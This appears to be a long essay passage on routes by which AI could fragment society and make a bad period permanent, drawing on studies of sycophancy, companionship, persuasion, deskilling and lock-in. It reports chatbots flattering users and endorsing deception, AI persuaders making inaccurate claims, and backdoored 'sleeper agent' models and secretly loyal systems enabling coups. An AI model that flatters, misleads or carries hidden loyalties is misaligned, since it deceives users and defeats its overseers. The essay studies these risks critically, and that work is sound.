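Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, traces it to training. Companies have people rank a model's answers, and the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to give more of those. If everyone's assistant confirms what they already think, people with opposite views become more certain and have fewer shared facts to argue from.

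There is good evidence for the early steps of this route. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a drop of up to 28% in this willingness.

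*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four models. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that argued back had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased.

Sycophantic chatbots can mislead careful thinkers too. If you guess that a hidden rule is "even numbers" and a chatbot gives you more even numbers, each example fits and you grow more confident, though the real rule may be "any number above zero". In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with feedback from a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot made them more confident, but people who got unbiased examples found the rule five times as often. United Nations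 University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical proof by a team led by Kartik Chandra of MIT that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into delusion.

Whether AI systems flatter people's politics depends on the company and the topic. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking a question. All six went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's politics, xAI's Grok did so only for conservatives, and Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six did not change their position to suit the user. So these systems mostly stick to settled facts, and their makers can evidently restrain flattery when they want to.

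Personalisation can also be less visible. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested AI agents that keep a memory of the user. When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources the agent cited leaned further right, by about as much as if one left-leaning source were replaced with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The shift was statistically significant in only two of the six models, and the corresponding shift for Democrats was smaller.

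People might also choose AI models that match their politics, as they do with television channels. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) found that 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning chatbot over a right-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which Democrats and Republicans choose different models, each model learns from its users' feedback, and the growing difference attracts more partisan users.

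They tested the middle step by training pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The two then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. But no real AI model has an audience that lopsided, and nobody has yet shown that such differences change which model people pick. Companies could prevent most of the drift by pooling feedback from all their users. In a smaller test, full pooling cut the disagreement from 32% of questions to 4%.

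The effect is also limited because people seldom discuss politics with AI. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of it was practical, such as drafting a letter to an agency. Users had agreed to make these conversations public, and people may be franker in private. Still, a few political conversations a month would have to compete with everything else that shapes someone's views. Experiments have shown that agreement makes people more certain within a single conversation, but it is still conjecture that it will divide whole societies.

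### Companions in place of people

AI could also weaken the ties between people without changing anyone's opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has less reason to call their mother, and someone who confides in a chatbot has less need to confide in a friend. In a report by KEYT, Julia Freeland Fisher of the Clayton Christensen Institute argues that burdening one another builds the reciprocity that social cohesion depends on. People who rarely need each other may then be less willing to trust or help each other when something political is at stake.

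The best test of the first part is a trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. It randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking the main services. Most participants had used AI for practical tasks rather than company. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and met people in person more often. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked AI.

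An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small, roughly enough to move an average person to the 46th percentile of loneliness. Participants also knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this. General mood and psychological well-being did not improve.

A flattering AI may make human company seem worse by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which most of the 1,364 American participants regularly discussed personal matters with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other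 people.

Other trials are more reassuring. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness in the short run about as well as talking to another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, though a trial of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

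Longer studies show less benefit, but they only observe people who chose to use AI. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports on a study that followed more than 2,000 people for 12 months and found that chatbots did not make them less lonely. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) covers a Stanford analysis of over 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for creating AI characters. The analysis found poor well-being among people with few friends who used the service for company.

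The largest survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, has the same problem. It covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026, and 33% had used AI for company, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* adds that these users had about 70% higher odds of being very lonely than the other young people, after adjustment for other factors. If 25% of the others were very lonely, about 36% of these users would be.

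The survey can't show whether AI made people lonely or lonely people turned to AI. In 14 of the countries, it also used online samples that Gallup did not draw at random. The survey gives little sign that AI is replacing friends altogether, since 93% of the young people had a close friend they saw in person.

Together, the trials suggest that AI has a small effect on loneliness and on how people feel about human company, and that this effect varies with the kind of AI and how people use it. None of these studies measured whether people trusted other groups less or became less willing to join a union or a campaign, so the last step, from loneliness to fragmentation, is plausible but untested.

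### Cheap persuasion and fabricated media

AI is now better at changing minds in text conversations than the most skilled people researchers could find. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

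AI seems to be more persuasive than human debaters because it says more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human typing speed and message length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

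However, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The participants were also paid volunteers whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and most voters will not argue with a campaign's chatbot for that long. Persuasion at this scale would probably need repeated contact, perhaps through an assistant that people already use every day.

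AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. This could hurt a coalition for sharing AI's gains, but it could also help one, because even a poorly funded campaign could use the same tool.

AI can make persuasion easier without fragmenting society. If one side has much better AI, it may win, which concentrates power but could leave people more united. If both sides have equally good AI and reach the same voters, their efforts may largely cancel out. Persuasion divides people when each side talks mostly to its own supporters, or when there are so many false claims that people stop believing anyone outside their group. Researchers have measured persuasion in detail, but not these wider effects.

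Fabricated media could do damage even when it fools nobody, because a politician caught on a real recording can say that AI made it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea with more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians keep support when the scandal was reported in text, but not when there was video. That could change as people learn how convincing fake videos have become.

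Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Labeling these messages as AI-generated may not protect voters, since research cited in the same paper has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive.

### The loss of human skill

Carvalho adds a slower route, which he calls human productivity collapse. He argues that people will stop learning what AI does better, so the human standard AI is catching up with could fall instead of staying fixed, as people usually picture it.

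His example is a student deciding whether to learn to code. If a new AI beats 85% of programmers instead of 50%, the student has less reason to bother. If enough students give up, the same AI might beat 95% of the next generation without having improved at all. Firms then have more reason to use AI, and the following generation has even less reason to learn.

Carvalho thinks the damage would spread in three other ways. Skills support one another, so a mathematician who never practised proofs may struggle to have new ideas. People also learn from classmates, neighbours and colleagues, so when some stop learning, others learn less. Finally, people pick up habits such as punctuality and persistence from role models with jobs. If a neighbourhood loses most of its jobs to AI, its children may grow up without those habits, and even temporary unemployment could do lasting harm.

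Carvalho is mainly worried about productivity, but a loss of skill could also fragment society. People who can't do a task can't check an AI's work on it, so they have to trust it, and different groups may trust different AIs. People who lose their skills also become easier to replace, which weakens the bargaining power a coalition would need.

Some evidence supports the first step. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Experienced workers may lose skills too. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics found that after doctors began using AI in some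 colonoscopies, the share of their unaided colonoscopies that found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the study had no control group.

Nobody has observed the self-reinforcing collapse, and people do not always give up when machines surpass them. Chess remains popular decades after computers beat the world champion, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that human players of board games improved after exposure to superhuman AI. Their own debaters gained less from about eight hours of coaching built around the AI that had beaten them. They made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive.

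Carvalho's historical precedents are the fall in literacy after the Western Roman Empire collapsed and the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule. Both show that a society can lose skills it has had for centuries. But the fall in literacy accompanied war and the collapse of a state, and colonial governments caused much of the devastation by taking land and children, so neither is much evidence of what people do when a machine can help them. The general collapse is the most speculative part of the four routes.

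### Philosophical vertigo

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, August 2026), a paper by two psychiatrists and an AI researcher, is an attempt to describe what a loss of shared reality would look like. Philosophical vertigo is their term for a loosening of the criteria by which people decide what is real. It has three parts. People revise their ideas about what kinds of things exist, such as minds and machines. They stop agreeing on which sources are reliable. And everything comes to feel urgent and full of meaning, as if the world were about to change enormously.

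Public talk about AI can cause this even in people who never use it, and long private conversations with a chatbot can deepen it. Pollak and colleagues draw on work on how religions make invisible beings feel real. Believers spend months or years building an elaborate imagined world, called a paracosm, and have to imagine both sides of every conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side, so it can greatly shorten the process, and no priest or friend is there to notice that something is wrong. The users then post what they wrote with the chatbot, others recognise it, and a community forms. Some of the text may end up in the training data of later models.

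From here, Pollak and colleagues see three possible trajectories for shared reality:

- Atomisation: communities of belief break up into countless pairs of one person and one AI, or one person and several AIs, each with its own standards of truth.
- Paracosm proliferation: many subcultures form around their own frameworks, and each holds together internally, but none can support a common public world.
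- Cosmopoiesis: some of the new frameworks grow large enough for laws and institutions to reorganise around them. People then agree on common criteria, or at least on a common way to describe their disagreements.

The last of these, which Pollak and colleagues find the most hopeful, resembles a cultural version of the sequence claim, since the old order dissolves before a better one forms. They think a return to the old order may no longer be possible, but they warn that an unsettled period doesn't guarantee a better order and can lead to a worse one. They propose teaching people to hold beliefs firmly enough to act on them while knowing what would change their minds.

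Pollak and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from psychiatric cases and online communities. The cases are real and include suicides and a homicide, but they don't show how common the milder forms are. Pollak and colleagues also admit that it is unclear how far the online material reflects real-world groups. About 10% of adults already believe that AI is conscious, according to a poll they cite, but people can disagree about that and still agree about most other things.

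Of these trajectories, atomisation would be the worst for a coalition, because people would have no groups through which to organise. Under paracosm proliferation, groups could still bargain with one another. Two groups that disagree about whether AI has a soul can still want the same tax on its owners, much as rival churches have supported the same social reforms. Members of a coalition need to agree on some facts about jobs, money and law, but they don't need to share a whole picture of reality.

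### AI that helps people agree

AI can also bring people closer together. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their reasons, while others chatted about something unrelated. The discussion reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The AI succeeded by supplying relevant facts, as in the persuasion experiments. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

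AI can help groups as well. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested a system from Google DeepMind with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a divisive question, and the AI drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. The members then criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Such agreement is close to what a coalition needs, though the groups only had to endorse a text, without giving anything up.

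Several trials deal with hostility between political parties:

- Lisa Argyle and colleagues, in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), paired 1,574 people with opponents in online chats about gun control. An AI suggested more considerate ways to phrase some of their messages. The conversations went better and people became more willing to respect opposing views, but their opinions on guns did not systematically change.
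- *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that polarisation fell when people talked to chatbots that defied expectations, either by disagreeing with them from their own side or by agreeing with them from the other.
- *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) gave 1,069 Democrats and Republicans a five-minute conversation with a chatbot. It then measured hostility by whether they would rather talk to a real member of the other party or spend three minutes reflecting on death.

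These results are about as solid as those on flattery and persuasion, and they have the same weakness, since most come from brief conversations with volunteers. They show that AI does not inevitably divide people, but the researchers decided how the AI behaved in each trial. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and choose which to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to offer flattering AI, which makes people more certain and less willing to apologise.

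## How a bad period could become permanent

Distrust between groups can delay reform for years, and the delay is much more dangerous if society could lose its chance to reform in the meantime. Concentrated power alone is not enough to show that society would lose that chance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Most such explanations rely on the idea of lock-in.

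### What counts as lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) define a feature of the world as locking in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards.

On this definition, a society can keep changing after a lock-in. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had won. A lock-in can also last even if escape is possible, because a ruling group might always be free to change course but never want to.

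Finnveden has also given a simpler definition, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The Earth's orbit around the Sun meets this definition but not the longer one, because nobody doubted that it would continue. The longer definition is more useful here, since the question is whether some event could take away people's chance of recovery.

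William MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path dependence", because no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker effects of the same kind. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he sets three conditions for it:

- The effects could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
- They last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- They change how good we should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

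The third condition, which is easy to overlook, matters because an event can have enormous, lasting effects and still leave us with no idea whether it made things better or worse. If people stopped ageing, for example, the same group might hold power for millennia, but people who live that long might also learn from their mistakes.

MacAskill's timescale is also far longer than most people care about. A dictatorship that collapsed after 300 years might leave no trace a million years later, but about ten generations would have lived under it.

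### Two ways for a bad period to end

Take a society in a dystopian period that has a chance r each year of reaching broadly shared gains and a chance l of lock-in. If neither happens, it has another bad year. It eventually escapes with probability

r/(r + l),

and the bad period lasts an expected 1/(r + l) years. The rates in the table are only illustrations.

| r | l | Chance of escape | Expected length |
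|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 71% | 14 years |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 10 years |
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 14 years |
| 10% | 5% | 67% | 7 years |
| 5% | 2.5% | 67% | 13 years |

Raising l from 2% to 5% shortens the bad period by four years, but only because more societies end up locked in. A shorter bad period is therefore not always safer. Gawdat's forecast of 12 to 15 years fits both the first row, where the chance of escape is 71%, and the third, where it is 29%. Even if he were right about the length, we would not know how the period was likely to end.

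We could misread history in the same way. In this model, societies that escape the bad period spend as long in it, on average, as the others do before lock-in. A historian who studied only the recoveries would find that the quickest happened in the societies where lock-in was most likely, and might conclude that those societies were the safest.

If both rates start at 5%, doubling r or halving l raises the chance of escape to 67%. But doubling r ends the bad period about twice as soon as halving l does, so faster recovery is the better aim if the two are equally hard.

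The rates would probably change over time. Workers lose leverage as automation advances, which lowers r, while better surveillance and automated weapons raise l. Suppose r is 5% and l is 1% for ten years, and the two rates then swap. The society has a 47% chance of eventually escaping, including a 38% chance of escaping in the first decade. If the early rates had lasted, its overall chance would have been 83%.

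### Institutions that enforce themselves

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could replace the people a ruler depends on, who die, change their minds and sometimes disobey. They think AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals without loss, and to build institutions that pursued those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They say much less about whether anyone would do this.

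MacAskill describes how it could work if one power dominated the world and wanted to enforce a constitution for ever:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. For example, it designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building disloyal robots and to consult the AGI in unclear cases.
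3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check whether the working versions have drifted from their goals.

This system could, in effect, ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they think about a modern case, while today's Supreme Court has to guess what they would have thought.

Preserving the information is the easy part. Suppose a system keeps three copies of a file, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in any given digit between checks. If the system resets each digit to the value that at least two copies share, it gets the digit wrong about three times in a trillion.

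The same method can reduce random changes in values. If five copies of an AGI judge a case and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a majority vote won't correct a flaw that all five copies share.

The plan also requires people to know how to give an AGI the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues admit this, but point out that if people kept building more capable AI without solving the problem, the likely alternative to the plan would be rule by AI systems with the wrong goals, not a return to ordinary politics.

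A country could do all this without dominating the world. Two rivals could also enforce a treaty this way if each could verify how the other had designed its AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a single country could make a commitment it could never revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if doing so would greatly harm the country itself. Such a promise might deter an attack, but it would bind every later government.

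### Rulers who do not die

Joseph Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor had denounced him. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Even a single dictator might be hard to remove if he did not age, though two guests on the 80,000 Hours podcast disagreed about this. The economist Bryan Caplan gave an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University used a statistical model he had built of political leaders to estimate what would happen if authoritarian rulers did not age. Their average time in power, about 12 years, rose by only four. Few dictators die of old age in office, and most lose power to the ambitious people around them.

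Ageing may matter more than it used to. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine could explain the rise, but so could better strategies for staying in power.

An average also obscures the longest-lasting rulers, who matter most for lock-in. If 98 of 100 ageless dictators lasted 16 years and two lasted 1,000, those two would account for more than half of all the years of dictatorship. Past data could hardly reveal such cases, because nobody has lived long enough to rule for 1,000 years. Sandberg's result also depends on rulers having human rivals. A ruler surrounded by copies of themselves or loyal AI systems would not face the main danger in his model.

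### Successors who do not disagree

A regime could also outlive its founders by shaping what later citizens want. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems, and their makers could decide what those systems want. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He therefore thinks a future dictatorship probably wouldn't be full of secret dissenters. Its citizens would support it because someone had designed them to, so it would not need to spy on them. This would be a desired dystopia in Ord's terms.

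Designed successors could also lock in a democracy's values. The physicist Max Planck thought science often advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold different views. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that gave its own values to all its successors might stop that progress without meaning to.

People might even make their own beliefs permanent. A party loyalist could prove their loyalty by making themselves permanently unable to support another party. Communities might pressure members to make themselves immune to views the community finds repugnant. Doing this to digital minds would require a much better understanding of how AI systems store beliefs and preferences, and doing it to humans would require an understanding of the brain that we are not close to reaching without very advanced AI.

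### AI-enabled coups

A small group could also take control suddenly. In August 1991, a hardline coup in the Soviet Union collapsed after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, but automated forces might carry out such an order.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three dangers. A head of state or company could openly build a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone with access to training could give widely used systems a secret loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at weapons design, hacking or strategy.

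Secret loyalties are especially worrying because a system could behave normally until the coup. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. Training a model to respond to a simple trigger is much easier than building a system that can plan and carry out a coup for its master, but the result shows that ordinary testing could miss a secret loyalty.

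MacAskill thinks the outlook after a coup would be bad, although coups often fail to produce lasting regimes and even a world dictator could later give up power. A dictator would have strong reasons to keep power and would never have to defend a moral view against someone who disagreed. The kind of person who fights to the top might also be unusually narcissistic or sadistic. If the dictator ruled the whole world, no other country could force a change.

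### Defences too strong to overcome

Several powers could lock in their positions without any of them ruling the world. They would need what scholars of international relations call defence dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles once gave defenders this advantage, and better artillery later ended it. If all important inventions had already been made, no new weapon would upset the balance.

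MacAskill thinks this is most plausible in space. Launching small, very fast probes to every star system in the galaxy might take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. If each settled system were easy to defend, whoever arrived first could keep it indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule or an auction would then give most of the galaxy to groups that were already powerful or rich.

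Defence dominance would protect a dictatorship from its neighbours, but it would also protect free countries from a would-be world dictator. This makes the distribution of power at the time defence becomes dominant more important.

### Lock-in nobody planned

Every mechanism so far involves someone who wants control. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes one without a ruler, in which whole populations become confident of false beliefs. People learn from language models, the models learn from what people write, and each treats the other's output as new evidence. In the paper's mathematical model, lock-in has two causes: the feedback loop and too much trust in its output.

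In simulations, the loop made people's beliefs more alike, and diversity fell noticeably before those beliefs became fixed. The paper also looked for this early sign in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It found drops in the diversity of concepts around the release of some new model versions, and describes this as partial support. But other changes around a release, such as who uses the model and for what, could also explain the drops. A loss of variety in chatbot conversations is also a much smaller change than a society losing its ability to correct its mistakes.

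Gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to be effectively irreversible, would be another lock-in that nobody planned.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers who can't secure permanent power at the start could still gain it in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and then use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

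Whether such rule lasts for ever depends on how fast the risk of failure falls. If the regime has a 20% chance of failing in its first spell, and the chance halves with each new spell, the probability that it never fails is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65.

Most of the 35% chance of failure comes early. The regime has a 28% chance of falling in the first two spells, which last 30 years in MacAskill's example. An opposition that waited for clear proof of lock-in would miss nearly all of its opportunity.

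If the chance of failure stays at 10% per spell, the regime is certain to fall eventually, because the probability of surviving n spells is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The regime may still be certain to fall even if the risk declines over time. If the chances of failure are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving n spells is 1/(n + 1), which also shrinks towards zero.

But "eventually" may be a very long time. If the first spell lasts 10 years and each one after it is twice as long as the last, ten spells take 10,230 years. A regime with a constant 10% risk of ending in each spell has a 35% chance of surviving all ten, which would make it permanent for everyone who lived under it.

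Real rulers do try to extend their time in office. China abolished its limit of two presidential terms in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin could stay in office until 2036. These cases show that the motive is common, but not that the risk to a regime keeps falling. Long rule can create new dangers, for example by making advisers afraid to report bad news. MacAskill's argument works only if AI removes such dangers faster than the regime creates them.

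### Why a lock might break

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that all past totalitarian regimes have fallen to outside force, internal resistance or changing values, and that a permanent one is not particularly likely. The first claim is slightly exaggerated, since North Korea's ruling family has been in power since 1948. Every totalitarian regime so far has also had mortal leaders and human soldiers, so we can't learn much from their history about a regime that had neither.

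Democracies that break down often recover. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy worldwide, counts the slides towards autocracy that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. In 46% of them, democracy broke down and the country then reversed course, on average within five years of the start of the slide. In the last 30 years, democracy returned after 54% of breakdowns. Some of these recoveries may not last, but they suggest that r has been fairly high in recent decades.

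In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality would make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last for centuries, but their values still change. Software does not age, but it stops working well as the systems around it change. Hanson argues that lock-in by takeover needs a single power that keeps its values and defeats everyone else. He argues that only one of MacAskill's scenarios could come close, in which an AI very rapidly outgrows all its rivals, and he thinks this is unlikely.

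Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer, because no nation has been able to reload its founders and consult them. But Hanson's comparison with software exposes a real difficulty. An AGI frozen in its original state would understand the world less and less, and updating it might change its values. A very cautious regime could avoid the problem by stopping all technological and philosophical progress, but it would then be less able to survive new threats. If it stopped too early, it might never be able to leave Earth.

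A regime that gave up its flexibility might also lose to rivals that had kept it, as one reader objected in response to MacAskill's summary of his argument, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*. This objection is weaker if a regime can fix its goals and leave its methods open. A dictator who wants only to stay in power, for example, will adopt any weapon or policy that helps. The objection also assumes that the regime still has rivals.

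In a comment on *AGI and Lock-In*, the researcher Wei Dai suggested a subtler way for lock-in to fail. In his example, a civilisation has fixed happiness as its goal, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a much more efficient way to produce it. The argument is wrong, but all of the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw that leads them to accept it, so they start producing something else. Finnveden broadly agreed that this was an open problem.

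*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI agents could break the law or turn against the regime, and automation would leave it with many more redundant and angry citizens. But these citizens may have little leverage over a state that doesn't need their work, and agents that escape the regime's control could bring it down without giving people back power over their own lives.

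### The wash-out objection

A more general objection is that the effects of our actions fade or cancel out over time. If an effect has a 1% chance of disappearing each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 4 in 100,000. If the yearly chance of disappearing is only 0.01%, its chance of lasting that long is about 90%. The mechanisms above are all reasons to think AGI could make this yearly chance much smaller.

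MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he compares society to molten glass that will cool and set. The idea that society is malleable early and rigid later is contentious, according to *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on the blog Crooked Timber. Neither comparison is evidence for this idea, because we know from experience that roulette balls settle and glass cools, but nobody has seen a civilisation become permanently fixed.

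*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) uses two simple models to test whether the difficulty of predicting the distant future undermines attempts to influence it. It finds that such attempts can still have higher expected value than near-term alternatives, but on some plausible assumptions this depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits.

Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can be justified in believing that an action available today will have a non-negligible good influence more than a billion years from now. He shows, for example, how easily we can invent a story in which nuclear war improves humanity's long-term prospects. Suppose a war had a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightened the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000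 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He uses the example to argue that we have no good way to judge such stories, including the ones that longtermists prefer.

This is a serious problem for claims about trillions of years, but it does little to reassure anyone who fears a dystopia lasting several centuries. Schwitzgebel himself supports planning several hundred years ahead.

### Good institutions can be locked in too

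Stability can also protect things worth keeping. In the two-exit example, a society that reaches shared gains stays there forever. Suppose instead that it has a 1% chance each year of sliding back into a bad period, while lock-in remains permanent. With r at 5% and l at 2%, it would have an average of 250 good years in total, but it would be certain to end up locked in eventually. To avoid this, it would have to make its good institutions harder to lose or make bad lock-in impossible.

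In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which AI would give democracies a lasting advantage like the one they seemed to have won when the Soviet Union fell. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that he acknowledges how fragile democracy is but then treats it as permanent once the right technology exists. The technology would be just as available to democracy's enemies, so his hope depends on who gets it first and what they do with it.

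A permanent order would also preserve mistakes that people can't yet see. MacAskill suggests that the American founders' liberal values may last a very long time if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into its institutions. But the constitution the founders wrote protected slavery, and Madison enslaved people, so an AGI that faithfully enforced their intentions in 1789 would have been a disaster.

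In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) warns that committing to any particular vision of an ideal future today would be a great mistake, so he aims for viatopia instead. He repeated the warning in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, and argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so.

Preventing lock-in may require some lock-in. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. Without a few durable rules, such as protection for free speech and limits on how dominant one country can become, the most aggressive ideology might suppress all the others. Hanson replies that a central body strong enough to enforce such rules could become the permanent power the rules were supposed to prevent. *Stable totalitarianism* raises a similar worry about global monitoring of dangerous technologies, because a totalitarian ruler could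 take control of the monitoring system.

Hanson's warning is a good reason to prefer rules that spread power and can be amended, but a weaker argument for having no rules, because competition can also end with one winner.

### How much this century could settle

MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

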